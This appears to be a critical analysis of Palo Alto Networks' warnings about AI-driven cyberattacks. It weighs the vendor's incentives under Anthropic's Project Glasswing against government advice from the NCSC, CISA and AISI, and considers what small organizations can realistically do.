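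The blog also took the legal disclaimer under the post as proof that investors were the real audience. That is weak evidence, because the post discussed future products, and listed American companies routinely add such disclaimers when they do that. The June call is better evidence, because Arora repeated the year-in-three-weeks claim and the 25-minute figure to investors. He also said Unit 42 had run the simulation "earlier this year", although the company had published the result by February 2025.

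flyingpenguin's most serious charge concerns Project Glasswing. Anthropic restricts a model because it is dangerous, gives selected companies access and usage credits, and those companies then vouch for the danger and sell protection against it. The credits themselves are a minor incentive. Divided equally among the more than 50 original members, $100 million comes to less than $2 million each, or about an hour and a half of Palo Alto Networks' revenue at the time. Access is worth more. In August, Palo Alto Networks added Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 to its consulting service, so it now profits from selling work with a model that many customers cannot get directly.

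The strongest reply is that the company also published evidence that made it look bad. It disclosed 23 CVEs in its own products in one day and credited AI with finding most of them. Ransomware groups later exploited one of the 23. A company interested only in publicity would have preferred to find flaws in someone else's software. But a vendor has to announce flaws that customers must patch, and the disclosure also advertised the scanning service.

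AISI's tests are harder to dismiss because it has no security products to sell. Its results on simulated networks support the warning about autonomous attacks, but they do not show that customers need a single platform or a response time under ten minutes.

The blog also claimed that customers were moving money from basic measures to AI products, but it gave no figures. Anyone who followed all four steps would still patch faster and reduce exposure. In November, however, Arora said the most important part of the response was replacing more than $1 trillion of old technology with real-time platforms, which he ranked above patching and virtual patching. The NCSC and CISA advise starting with systems exposed to the internet, which is the better order for anyone with a limited budget.

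Palo Alto Networks' least defensible claim, made in its April guide, is that "mostly protected" organizations are effectively unprotected. Partial protection often works, as the failed ARTEX intrusions showed, and a small organization that believed the claim might give up on measures it could afford.

### Who cannot follow the advice

A small company would struggle most with the last step. Keeping one person on watch around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees even without holidays. Many firms don't have that many people in their whole IT department, so they would have to rely on automation or hire an outside service. Arora favors hiring an outside service. CTech quoted him as saying that security should be "more done by us than the customers themselves". Outsourcing makes sense for many small firms, but it gives a supplier deep access to their systems,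 and the ConnectWise compromise showed how one supplier can expose thousands of customers.

The NCSC meant its advice for organizations of any size. According to Computer Weekly, it recommended Cyber Essentials, a British certification for basic security measures. That is a more realistic starting point for a small business than XDR on every machine.

The company's free trial excluded public sector customers and existing users of the three products. Procurement rules may explain the public sector exclusion, but it left out public hospitals and local governments, which often have old equipment and little money for security.

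Lack of access to Mythos is a smaller obstacle than it seems. The Australian agency ASD said researchers had reproduced many of Mythos's discoveries with cheap open-weight models, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. Defenders can use those models too, but they still need a harness and people to check the results. TechRadar raised a longer-term concern that organizations outside the United States could come to depend for their defenses on a model that a foreign government or a single company controls.

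Many organizations already know of more flaws than they can fix. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* argues that new models have made finding flaws much faster without speeding up fixes, and that the US government has concentrated on restricting models when operators of critical infrastructure need help defending themselves. A water utility with two technicians and 200 known flaws would gain more from a third technician than from a model that finds another 50 flaws.
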